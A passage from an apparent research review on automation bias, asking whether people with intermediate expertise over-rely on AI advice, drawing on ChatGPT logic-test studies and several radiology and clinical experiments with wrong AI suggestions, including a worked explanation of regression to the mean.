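The other version of the argument is about people who overrate their understanding of AI. The most relevant evidence comes from Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. They asked Americans to solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test with ChatGPT open beside the questions, and required them to send it at least one message per problem. In a second study, they added a group without ChatGPT and promised a small bonus for accurate self-estimates.

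| Group | People | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Second study, without ChatGPT | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 |

Participants with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.5 to 4 points. Those without it overestimated by nearly the same amount, so ChatGPT raised actual and expected scores about equally.

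Fernandes and colleagues also gave the ChatGPT users a 31-item questionnaire about their understanding of AI. Those who gave themselves higher ratings for technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Each correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Self-rated practical skill with AI was not significantly related to overestimation in either study.

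These results don't show that people who know more about AI are more overconfident, because the questionnaire measured self-rated knowledge. People who tend to overrate themselves will probably overrate both their understanding of AI and their test scores, which would produce a correlation even if real knowledge had no effect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Self-ratings also seem to predict behavior poorly. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-rated AI knowledge predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model on a science task nor how well they did.

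Fernandes and colleagues also did not measure how often people accepted wrong answers from ChatGPT, because they recorded no answers from participants before they consulted it. Many participants probably accepted its mistakes. ChatGPT scored 13.65 on average when it answered alone, slightly better than the people using it, and 59% of participants in the first study described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking its answer. But participants who rated their technical understanding higher scored about the same as everyone else, so they could have accepted more wrong answers only if they also got more of the other questions right.

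The correlation also fits poorly with a peak in the middle. If it reflects a steady rise, people with the highest self-rated understanding are the most overconfident, but a middle peak requires overconfidence to fall among them. The researchers did not report a test for such a fall.

People with intermediate skill didn't stand out either. Low scorers overestimated themselves more than high scorers, as in the Dunning-Kruger effect. But a statistical model that separated general overconfidence from poor self-knowledge showed no sign that low scorers were worse at judging their own performance, although it did show this among people who worked without AI. ChatGPT had pulled most scores into a narrow range, so differences in people's own ability had less effect on how well they did or how well they could judge it.

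### What is left of the argument

When applied to task skill, the argument fails at the step from overconfidence to overreliance. If people with a little knowledge of a task are the most overconfident about it, they should be the most likely to reject AI advice, so underreliance should peak in the middle of the skill range. He and colleagues' results fit this prediction better than a peak in overreliance, although they can't establish that overconfidence was the cause.

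A little task knowledge could still lead to overreliance in another way, by making wrong advice seem plausible. Atir and Dunning found that introductory training gives people a rough framework into which they can fit plausible but wrong ideas. Someone who has taken one finance course might accept a chatbot's false claim about bonds because it resembles something from a lecture, while an expert would see the mistake. This would make overreliance peak at intermediate expertise only if complete beginners were more suspicious than people with some training when they don't understand a claim. Beginners might just as easily defer to the AI because they have no answer of their own.

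The version about AI familiarity is still possible. People with more confidence in AI take more of its advice, and Colombatto and colleagues found that frequent users of generative AI copied slightly more of it (r = 0.16). But there is no evidence that people with middling knowledge of AI overrate their understanding most. To find out, researchers would need to give people a proper test of AI knowledge, ask them to estimate their scores, and count their harmful switches. Horowitz and Kahn gave a short AI quiz and recorded every switch, but they measured people's confidence in their ability to recognize aircraft.

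## Clinicians at three or four levels of experience given wrong AI findings

In three medical studies, researchers showed wrong AI findings to clinicians at three or four levels of experience. This design can directly test whether clinicians with intermediate experience follow wrong advice most, and none of the three studies found that they do. In each study, the most experienced clinicians gave up the smallest share of their right answers, though the groups were small. The researchers grouped clinicians only by experience, so the results apply to intermediate knowledge of the task, not of AI.

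### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from a new AI system. The researchers controlled these suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. According to *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), an article for patients, category 1 means nothing looks abnormal, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless finding that needs an early recheck, 4 a suspicious abnormality and 5 a probable cancer. The rating isn't a diagnosis, but it helps doctors decide what to do next, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press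 release from the Radiological Society of North America. A rating of 4 for a harmless cyst could lead to a needless biopsy, and a rating of 2 for a tumor could delay treatment.

The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The averages for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Accuracy, right suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion |
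|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups scored almost the same. Someone with five months of practice should be less accurate than someone with nearly 11 years, so the novices probably reached about 80% by often following the AI's advice. Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read mammograms without suggestions, so we don't know how accurate each group was alone. The novices' drop from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

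A simple model can separate a radiologist's unaided accuracy from her tendency to follow the system. Suppose she would rate half of the mammograms correctly on her own, and adopts the system's rating 60% of the time when it differs from hers. She then corrects 30 of every 50 mistakes when the system is right, reaching 80% accuracy, and abandons 30 of every 50 correct ratings when it is wrong, dropping to 20%. These scores nearly match the novices'. In general, if *u* is her unaided accuracy and *f* is how often she adopts a rating that differs from hers, her accuracy is *u* + (1 − *u*)*f* with right suggestions and *u*(1 − *f*) with wrong ones, so the difference between the two accuracies is *f*.

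By this calculation, the novices switched to the AI's suggestion in about 60% of disagreements, the middle group in 57% and the most experienced in 37%. Their unaided accuracy would have been about 49%, 57% and 72%. These estimates depend on the assumptions that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others, and that people switched to right and wrong suggestions equally often. If they switched to right suggestions more readily, their harmful switch rates were lower than estimated here.

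Without that assumption, a small middle peak is possible. Suppose the novices would have been right 40% of the time alone and the middle group 55%. With wrong suggestions, the novices were right 19.8% of the time and the middle group 24.8%, so the novices would have lost about 50% of their right answers and the middle group about 55%. A 15-point gap in solo accuracy is large for eight more months of mammography, but the middle group had also been in radiology for nearly twice as long (5.4 years on average, against 2.8), according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), an article on a radiology news site.

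When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the middle group was five points more accurate than the novices, but individual readers varied so much that this difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. The middle group could be anywhere from six points less accurate than the novices to 16 points more accurate. The 21-point difference between the middle group and the most experienced readers is well beyond its margin of error, even though the top group had only five people.

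Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly the suggestions biased people's ratings. When the suggested category was too high, the average bias score was 4.0 for the novices, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. The novices' score was significantly higher than both of the others. The middle group's bias score was slightly closer to that of the most experienced than to the novices', whereas its accuracy was much closer to the novices'. This may be because the accuracy figures also include suggestions that were too low. It may also be because a rating one category off lowers accuracy as much as a rating three categories off, so the middle group could have moved less far toward the high suggestions and still missed the correct category.

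Diagnostic Imaging reports that the novices gave the system a median score of nine out of ten for accuracy and gave their own ratings a two. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this lack of confidence made the novices more vulnerable to wrong AI findings. This explanation fits the evidence that people who doubt themselves take more advice, and it contradicts the idea that beginners follow AI because they are overconfident.

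These effects would probably not be the same size in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a system that errs on 12 of 40 cases is far less accurate than those in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. These limitations cast less doubt on the difference between the groups, because all three worked under the same conditions.

### Real false alarms in brain scans

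In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once unaided and once with a commercial detection program.

Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience, three were certified radiologists with two to three years, and three were certified neuroradiologists with four to 14 years. The wrong findings were real errors by the program, which had flagged normal anatomy, such as a looping vessel, as an aneurysm on ten scans. The readers looked at the program's marks first, then rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). Each group gave 30 ratings of the ten false alarms.

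| Without AI → with AI | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms rated certainly clear | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| MRI follow-ups advised for false alarms | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Sensitivity (aneurysms found) | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity (patients correctly cleared) | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |

Without the program, all three groups judged these vessels about equally well. When the program falsely flagged them, the share that the residents rated certainly clear fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The middle group's share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and the neuroradiologists' stayed at 63.3%. Only the residents' ratings changed significantly.

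Some of these changes were small. A reader who moved from "certainly clear" to "likely clear" still had the right answer, and the drop in the residents' specificity was not statistically significant. But doubt alone can lead to more tests, and the residents advised follow-up MRIs for 12 more of the 30 false alarms when they had the program's help.

The program also helped the residents most. The scans contained 12 aneurysms, so three residents had 36 chances to find one. They found about 25 without the program and all 36 with it. The other two groups had little room to improve.

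Whether the residents' reliance did more good than harm depends on how common aneurysms are. Half the scans in the experiment had a false alarm, but Kim and colleagues also consider a realistic population in which 2% of people have an aneurysm. They assume a program that detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy people. In 1,000 patients, it would raise about 18 true alarms and 162 false ones. If residents responded as they did in the experiment, they would find about six more aneurysms with the program than without it and advise about 65 more MRI follow-ups for healthy people. This could be worthwhile, depending on the cost of the scans and how many of the extra aneurysms need treatment. Teaching residents to ignore the program would prevent the unnecessary scans, but they would miss the extra aneurysms.

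The neuroradiologists' resistance might be weaker in practice. Two readers told the researchers they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, and Kim and colleagues heard similar comments from some of the more experienced readers. With only three people in each group, one unusually cautious or trusting reader could also have shifted a group's results substantially.

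### Ear infections and the automation bias ratio

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested many more people but gave them only three wrong suggestions. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors, who diagnosed each as normal, acutely infected or containing fluid without acute infection. Participants then diagnosed the same photographs in a new order, with probability scores from an invented AI system whose top diagnosis was right for 18 of them.

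The researchers report an "automation bias" ratio for each group, which is the number of initially correct answers that people abandoned when the AI was wrong, divided by the number they kept. Across all groups, participants abandoned 174 and kept 148, for a ratio of 1.2. The harmful switch rate instead divides the 174 abandoned answers by all 322 initially correct answers, which gives 54%. A ratio of *r* is equivalent to a harmful switch rate of *r* ÷ (1 + *r*).

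The accuracy figures in the table below cover only the three photographs with wrong AI suggestions. The last row shows how often people corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right, calculated from a similar ratio for rejected corrections.

| | Students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 78 | 74 | 34 |
| Accuracy alone | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
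| Accuracy with wrong suggestion | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Automation bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Harmful switch rate | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Wrong answers corrected when AI was right | 48% | 50% | 57% | 60% |

Wrong AI advice led the most experienced doctors to abandon nearly half of their right answers. Their accuracy fell by 20 points, more than in any other group. They were more likely than the others to keep any given right answer, but they had more right answers to lose. The two middle groups lost the least, at 16 and 15 points. Hedman and colleagues conclude that the AI did not mislead the most experienced doctors, because their ratio was 0.9 and the paper treats a ratio above 1 as a sign that people were misled.

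The more experienced doctors followed correct advice more often than the students did and wrong advice less often. This suggests that experience helped them tell the two apart, because stubbornness alone would have made them reject more of both.

The differences are uncertain, though. The students started with only about 77 right answers on the three photographs and the most experienced doctors with about 57, so the gap between harmful switch rates of 58% and 47% could easily be due to chance. The three photographs were also unusually hard. Participants got 41% of them right on their own, compared with 67% of the other photographs.

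Some people would have changed their answers without AI advice. When the AI agreed with a right first answer, participants still switched to a wrong one 9% of the time. People who are guessing are probably even less consistent, so some of the apparent harmful switches on the hard photographs may have been new guesses, especially among the students. To measure this, the researchers would have needed a group that diagnosed the photographs twice without AI.

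### Comparisons of two groups

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Students said that its diagnosis had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, the two groups gained almost equally (13.0 and 14.7 points), even though the qualified radiographers changed their minds less often, so they too seem to have been better at choosing which advice to take.

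Each participant saw only three examinations, so the results for wrong AI diagnoses rest on 53 final decisions by students and 39 by qualified radiographers. Rainey and colleagues recorded experience in detail, from the first year of a degree to more than 20 years of practice, but merged these levels into two groups to have enough people in each. With only two groups, they could not have detected a peak at intermediate experience.

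Experience didn't help in every comparison. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, asked 22 endoscopists to look for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of the esophagus. After wrong AI advice, the 18 non-experts gave up 15 of their 52 right answers (29%) and the four experts gave up five of their 18 (28%). The non-experts had practiced for ten years on average and the experts for 15, so the non-experts were closer to intermediates than to beginners. They showed no sign of being at greater risk than the experts, but with only 18 right answers from the experts, the study could not have detected a moderate difference.

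### Cancers that the software missed

Software can mislead readers with false alarms, as in the aneurysm study, but also by marking nothing. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested the second problem with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system, while cameras tracked their eyes.

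On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second (0.44, down from 0.47), which the researchers interpret as less searching (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Ten readers are too few to compare levels of experience, but the result shows that long experience doesn't prevent errors of omission. Kim and colleagues did not test whether readers overlook aneurysms that the program misses, so their neuroradiologists might have been just as prone to such errors.

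The same screening readers seemed to resist false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy patients whose mammograms the AI had marked, up from 21% without its help. But the AI showed a suspicion score with each mark, and it marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they worked alone, but two did with the AI. They may have taken the low scores as reassurance that cancer was unlikely. If so, they were following the AI's advice here too, and it happened to help.

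### Where the middle groups fall

The middle group's results were close to the novices' in the mammography experiment, but closer to the specialists' in the aneurysm study. One reason may be that "moderately experienced" meant an average of 13 months of mammography in the first and two to three years of neuroradiology in the second. Clinicians might become more resistant to wrong findings over their first few years of specialist practice, though two small studies of different tasks aren't enough to establish this. The mammography study also had no group between those averaging 13 months and nearly 11 years of experience, so it could have missed a peak in that range.

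In one other study, an intermediate group agreed with wrong AI advice most. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, analyzed how 11 clinicians at four levels, from general practitioners to liver and bile duct radiologists, read ultrasound images with an AI assistant. When the assistant's top three suggestions were all wrong, the odds that radiology residents would agree with it were 1.4 times those for general practitioners, but the confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 4.1. The four levels did not differ significantly (p = 0.509). The result is compatible with agreement peaking at intermediate experience, declining steadily with experience, or not depending on experience at all.

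Most of the evidence suggests that overreliance declines with experience. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, also cites two studies in which experts were less susceptible to wrong AI advice. A large peak among clinicians with intermediate experience looks unlikely, but these studies are too small to rule out a modest one. If readers vary as much as they did in the mammography experiment, researchers would need about 100 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues had 11 in each of their two less experienced groups.

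Ranking people by years of practice would still be a problem with larger groups. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor's years of clinical work may not reflect their experience with ear infections.

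## Radiologists compared by measured skill instead of years

Two large reanalyses measured radiologists' skill by their accuracy without computer help rather than by years of practice. Neither supports the view that skill protects people from wrong advice. In the older one, detection software seemed to hurt the performance of the best mammogram readers, although chance could explain much of that result. In the newer one, neither experience nor measured skill reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI.

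### Fifty mammogram readers and an older detection program

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed a British trial of computer-aided detection, an older type of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians read 180 mammograms twice, once with the marks and once without, and decided which patients to recall for more tests. Sixty of the patients had cancer. The researchers who ran the trial had found no significant effect on accuracy and no sign that the software affected more and less able readers differently.

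Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that opposite effects were canceling out. They scored each reader on the unmarked mammograms as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy patients recalled. Someone who recalls 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy patients scores 0.60, and someone who recalls at random scores about zero. The readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers also rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software.

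They then fitted curves to estimate how the software's effect varied with the reader's skill and the cancer's difficulty. After looking at a plot of the results, they divided the readers into the six who scored at least 0.65 and the other 44, and the cancers into the 15 that at least half of the readers had missed and the other 45.

With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers found slightly more of the easier cancers, a rise in sensitivity of 1.6 percentage points. The six best readers found fewer of the harder cancers, and their sensitivity fell by 14.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Without the software, those six had recalled the patient in 36 of 89 recorded decisions about harder cancers. The drop is equivalent to about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 89.

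### Why a missing mark might mislead a good reader

The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. On the other 11 harder cancers, readers saw no marks or marks in the wrong place.

In an earlier paper, *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) suggested two ways in which missing marks could mislead readers. They might search an unmarked mammogram less carefully, or notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the software hadn't marked it. Readers had some reason to be reassured by an unmarked image, since the program placed about two marks on the average case and a case with none was more likely to be normal.

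To test the effect of the software's mistakes, Alberdi and colleagues put together 60 mammograms that included 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the mammograms with the software's output, and 19 others saw them without it.

| Software's output | Cancers recalled with software | Cancers recalled without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
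| No marks | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest when the software had marked nothing. But the researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they could not assign readers at random. The first group also recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, which suggests they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance accounts for nine points of every gap, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points in the last row. Taib and colleagues found that sensitivity fell sharply when modern AI missed cancers, which makes it more plausible that the missing marks contributed to the gap.

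The best readers also had more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones, as did the most experienced doctors in the ear-infection study. On their own, the best readers found 40% of the harder cancers, and the others found 29%.

However, if missing marks caused the harm in the 2013 analysis, the harm should be concentrated among cancers that the software missed. Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect on the six best readers when they analyzed the cancers the software marked separately from those it missed. Their fitted curves instead showed the largest loss among correctly marked cancers. For a reader with the top score and a cancer that 46% of readers missed, the estimated chance of recall fell from 71% to 28%.

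### Chest X-rays read by 140 radiologists

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger group of specialists, 140 radiologists. They used data from an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). Their analysis covered 324 patient cases and 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fractured rib.

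The radiologists rated the probability of each finding from 0 to 100, and the AI's predictions used the same scale. Of the 140 radiologists, 107 read 30 cases with AI and 30 different cases without it. The other 33 read the same 60 cases both ways, with at least two weeks between readings. Yu and colleagues compared the ratings with the average rating of five chest specialists. A radiologist who gave a finding 30 when the specialists averaged 10 had an error of 20. The benefit of AI was how much it reduced a radiologist's error.

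How much radiologists benefited from AI did not depend significantly on whether they had more than six years of experience, specialized in chest imaging or had used AI tools before. A model that combined all three factors predicted benefit no better. Radiologists it predicted would benefit more gained 0.07 points on average, while those it predicted would benefit less gained 0.09. Gains did vary between radiologists, though. Sorting them perfectly into those who gained more and those who gained less would have produced a gap of 0.83 points. These results don't rule out a peak at intermediate expertise, because each comparison had only two groups.

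The size of the AI's own errors made much more difference.

| Error in the AI's prediction | Average change in radiologists' error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 lower |
| 20–40 points | 1.5 higher |
| 40–60 points | 3.6 higher |
| 60–80 points | 6.6 higher |
| Over 80 points | 16.8 higher |

Errors of more than 80 points affected fewer than one in 500 assessments. Predictions more than 20 points too high made radiologists less accurate on average, but predictions up to 60 points too low made them more accurate. This seems to conflict with the mammography results, where the danger came from missed cancers. One possible reason is that radiologists working alone tended to overstate the chance of a finding, so a low prediction moved their estimates in the right direction.

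### How luck makes weaker readers seem to benefit

Yu and colleagues also tested whether less skilled radiologists benefited more from AI. When they measured benefit as each radiologist's error without AI minus their error with it, regression to the mean created a highly significant association, in which each extra point of unaided error went with an extra 0.357 points of benefit.

Regression to the mean is the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one, because the first result was partly luck and the same luck is unlikely to recur. Suppose four equally skilled radiologists each average ten mistakes per set of cases, and AI has no effect on them. The table shows what a researcher might find if the radiologists' luck varied in the first unaided set and was average after that.

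| Radiologist | Mistakes without AI, first set | Mistakes with AI | Apparent benefit | Mistakes without AI, second set | Benefit using second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | −4 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 10 | −2 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 10 | +2 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 14 | 10 | +4 | 10 | 0 |

Using the same results to measure skill and to calculate AI's benefit is a mistake, because a lucky set of cases makes a radiologist look both more skilled and less helped by AI. Judged on the first set alone, A wrongly appears to be the best reader and to be harmed by AI, while D wrongly appears to be the worst and to be helped by it.

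In this example, each extra mistake adds one to the apparent benefit, because all the differences between the radiologists come from luck. In real data, some of the differences come from skill. If the true benefit of AI has nothing to do with skill, the false association is

luck variance ÷ (skill variance + luck variance),

where variance is a measure of how much people's results differ. If luck accounts for a third of the total variance in unaided error, each extra point of error will seem to bring an extra 0.33 points of benefit.

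Split sampling avoids this problem by measuring skill and benefit on separate cases. Yu and colleagues used each unaided case in turn to calculate benefit, and estimated the radiologist's skill from all of that person's other unaided cases. A lucky reading could then affect only one of the two measures at a time. They also corrected for the smaller problem that luck in the skill score makes any true association look weaker than it is.

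With these corrections, the association between radiologists' unaided error and their benefit from AI was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who made larger errors without AI also tended to make larger errors with it.

### Whether luck explains the harm to the best mammogram readers

The 2013 analysis is open to the same objection. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the six best readers by their unaided results, then compared those same results with the aided ones. The six had probably been somewhat lucky, so they would probably have done worse the next time even without the software. Luck could have had a large effect, since Alberdi and colleagues found that readers in this trial made different decisions about the same mammogram with and without the software about 28% of the time. The software must have caused some of those changes, but people also contradict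 themselves when they reread difficult images.

Povyakalo and colleagues thought regression to the mean had little influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they found (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence, because with only 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 is compatible with a substantial relationship. The test also covered all 60 cancers, while the harm appeared among the 15 harder ones, where the six readers had their biggest advantage.

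By a rough calculation, luck could explain most of the 14.5-point fall. All 50 readers together found 30.6% of the harder cancers without the software, and the six best found 40.4%. If the six were really no better than average at finding these cancers, their score would be expected to drop by about ten points on a second reading even without the software. That would leave less than five points, or about four decisions out of 89, for the software to explain. If half of their advantage was real, luck would explain about five points and the software about ten.

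Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the gain among the other 44 readers. Even if they were really as good as the top six at finding the easier cancers, bad luck in the first reading would explain only about 0.3 points of their 1.6-point improvement.

The choice of cut-off also weakens the evidence of harm. Povyakalo and colleagues chose it after seeing the plot, and ten more readers scored just below it, between 0.60 and 0.65. A confidence interval calculated afterwards doesn't account for the freedom to put the cut-off where the difference looks largest. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and six people are too few to establish that software harms skilled readers, though their results can suggest it.

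Researchers could run a better test with the same 50 readers by ranking them on half of the mammograms, measuring the software's effect on the other half, and then swapping the halves.

### The largest benefit in the middle

Yu and colleagues also divided the range of unaided error into five equal parts. The table gives the average benefit in each part, first with skill and benefit measured on the same cases, then with them measured on separate cases.

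| Unaided error | Benefit, same cases | Benefit, separate cases | 95% interval, separate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (most skilled) | −1.15 | −0.25 | −0.70 to 0.21 |
| Second lowest | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.43 to 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.88 |
| Second highest | 0.98 | 0.30 | −0.49 to 1.09 |
| Highest (least skilled) | 0.41 | −0.42 | −2.18 to 1.13 |

The top row shows the same pattern as the 2013 study. AI seems to harm the most skilled radiologists when the same cases are used to measure both their skill and their benefit from AI. Most of this harm disappears when skill and benefit are measured on separate cases, and the remaining effect could easily be zero.

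With separate cases, the middle group benefited most. There is fairly good evidence that it gained more than the two more skilled groups, since its interval doesn't overlap with either of theirs. But the intervals for the two less skilled groups are so wide that benefit might keep rising as skill falls, level off or turn into harm. The groups cover equal ranges of error rather than equal numbers of people, so the most and least skilled groups probably contain few radiologists. Yu and colleagues did not set out to look for a peak, and their test for a straight-line relationship could miss one.

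The researchers repeated the analysis using the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the ratings separated patients with a finding from those without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The middle group again improved most, by 0.065, but the next less skilled group improved by almost as much, 0.057. The two most skilled groups also improved, although neither had when the researchers measured error. The evidence that improvement peaks in the middle group is therefore suggestive at best.

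If this middle peak is real, the middle group may have made enough mistakes for AI to help correct and had enough skill to recognize good advice. That would be more encouraging than the peak in Horowitz and Kahn's theory, in which people with intermediate knowledge rely on AI too much.

### Benefiting from AI and being misled by it

Average benefit is the gain from right advice minus the harm from wrong advice, so a peak in benefit is weak evidence of who is misled. Suppose two radiologists each read 100 X-rays and get 80 right, both with and without AI. One ignores the AI. The other uses it to correct ten mistakes but also abandons ten right answers because of it. The average benefit is zero for both radiologists, but only the second relies too much on the AI.

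The people who benefit most from the AI could also be the ones it misleads most often. About four fifths of the AI's predictions in Yu and colleagues' data were within 20 points of the specialists' average, so someone who followed the AI more readily would get plenty of good advice along with the bad. We therefore can't tell from the middle group's larger benefit whether it made more or fewer harmful switches than the other groups.

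Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists moved their ratings toward an AI's predictions but became no more accurate on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent and fell when its prediction was in an uncertain middle range, so the gains and harms cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated those predictions as independent evidence. For example, a radiologist who suspects fluid in the lungs because of a shadow may feel much surer when the AI gives fluid a high probability, even though its prediction could depend on the same shadow. The same radiologist can therefore rely too little on the AI in one case and too much in the next.

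Agarwal and colleagues also report that AI helped radiologists who were uncertain on their own and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. Regression to the mean could explain part of this result, because they sorted the readings by the same unaided ratings they used to calculate the effect. A rating of 50% is far from the right answer whether or not the finding is there, so a second reading would often be closer even without AI.

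The data could show more directly which radiologists AI misleads. Thirty-three radiologists read the same cases with and without AI, so researchers could take the findings that a radiologist judged correctly alone and the AI got wrong, then count how often the radiologist switched to the wrong answer with AI. Ranking the radiologists' skill on other cases would prevent a false link between skill and switching. The radiologists also read every case twice without AI, once with the patient's history and once without it, which would give some idea of how often they change their answers even without AI.

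### Later work on skill and AI

Skill may still make a difference, even though Yu and colleagues found no significant association. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analyzed all 227 radiologists in the experiment, again measuring skill and benefit on separate cases. He counted a rating as right if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. By this measure, AI raised accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%.

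Radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more from it. Each standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of lower unaided accuracy went with a gain 0.34 percentage points larger, though this result was just short of significance (p = 0.052). The difference doubled to 0.69 points (p = 0.005) when Martin also accounted for calibration, meaning how closely people's average confidence matched their accuracy. For example, if two radiologists are both right 90% of the time, one who is 91% confident on average is better calibrated than one who is 99% confident. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained more from AI (p = 0.026).

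When Martin considered calibration alone, it did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI. His coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration, so the most accurate radiologists were usually also the best calibrated. Their accuracy left them less to gain from AI, but better calibration was associated with a larger gain, so each relationship looked weaker when the other was ignored.

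The finding about accuracy is more robust than the one about calibration. Its direction was the same in every variation Martin tried, though it was not significant in a sample of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues'. The finding about calibration was not significant when he used another common measure of calibration (p = 0.24). Martin did not preregister the analysis, and like Yu and colleagues, he measured benefit, not how often wrong advice misled people.

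*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, comes closer to measuring overreliance. In its experiment, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and patients' clinical histories. Only the radiologists could use the histories, because the AI did not take them into account. When they saw AI predictions, they engaged less with the histories and stayed closer to the AI. Relying somewhat less on the histories is reasonable when AI makes the information from the image more precise, but the histories lost about 2.6 times as much of their value as they would have under the researchers' model of rational judgment. The loss appeared in all but the most skilled groups, which suggests that high skill protects against this kind of overreliance.

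Radiologists' agreement with AI may also peak in the middle. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) studied the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. Radiologists who engaged with AI a moderate amount agreed with it more often than those who engaged with it a little or a lot. But agreement, like the switching rate, doesn't show who was misled.

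## Advice and explanations from language models: lay people, clinicians, tutors and quiz players

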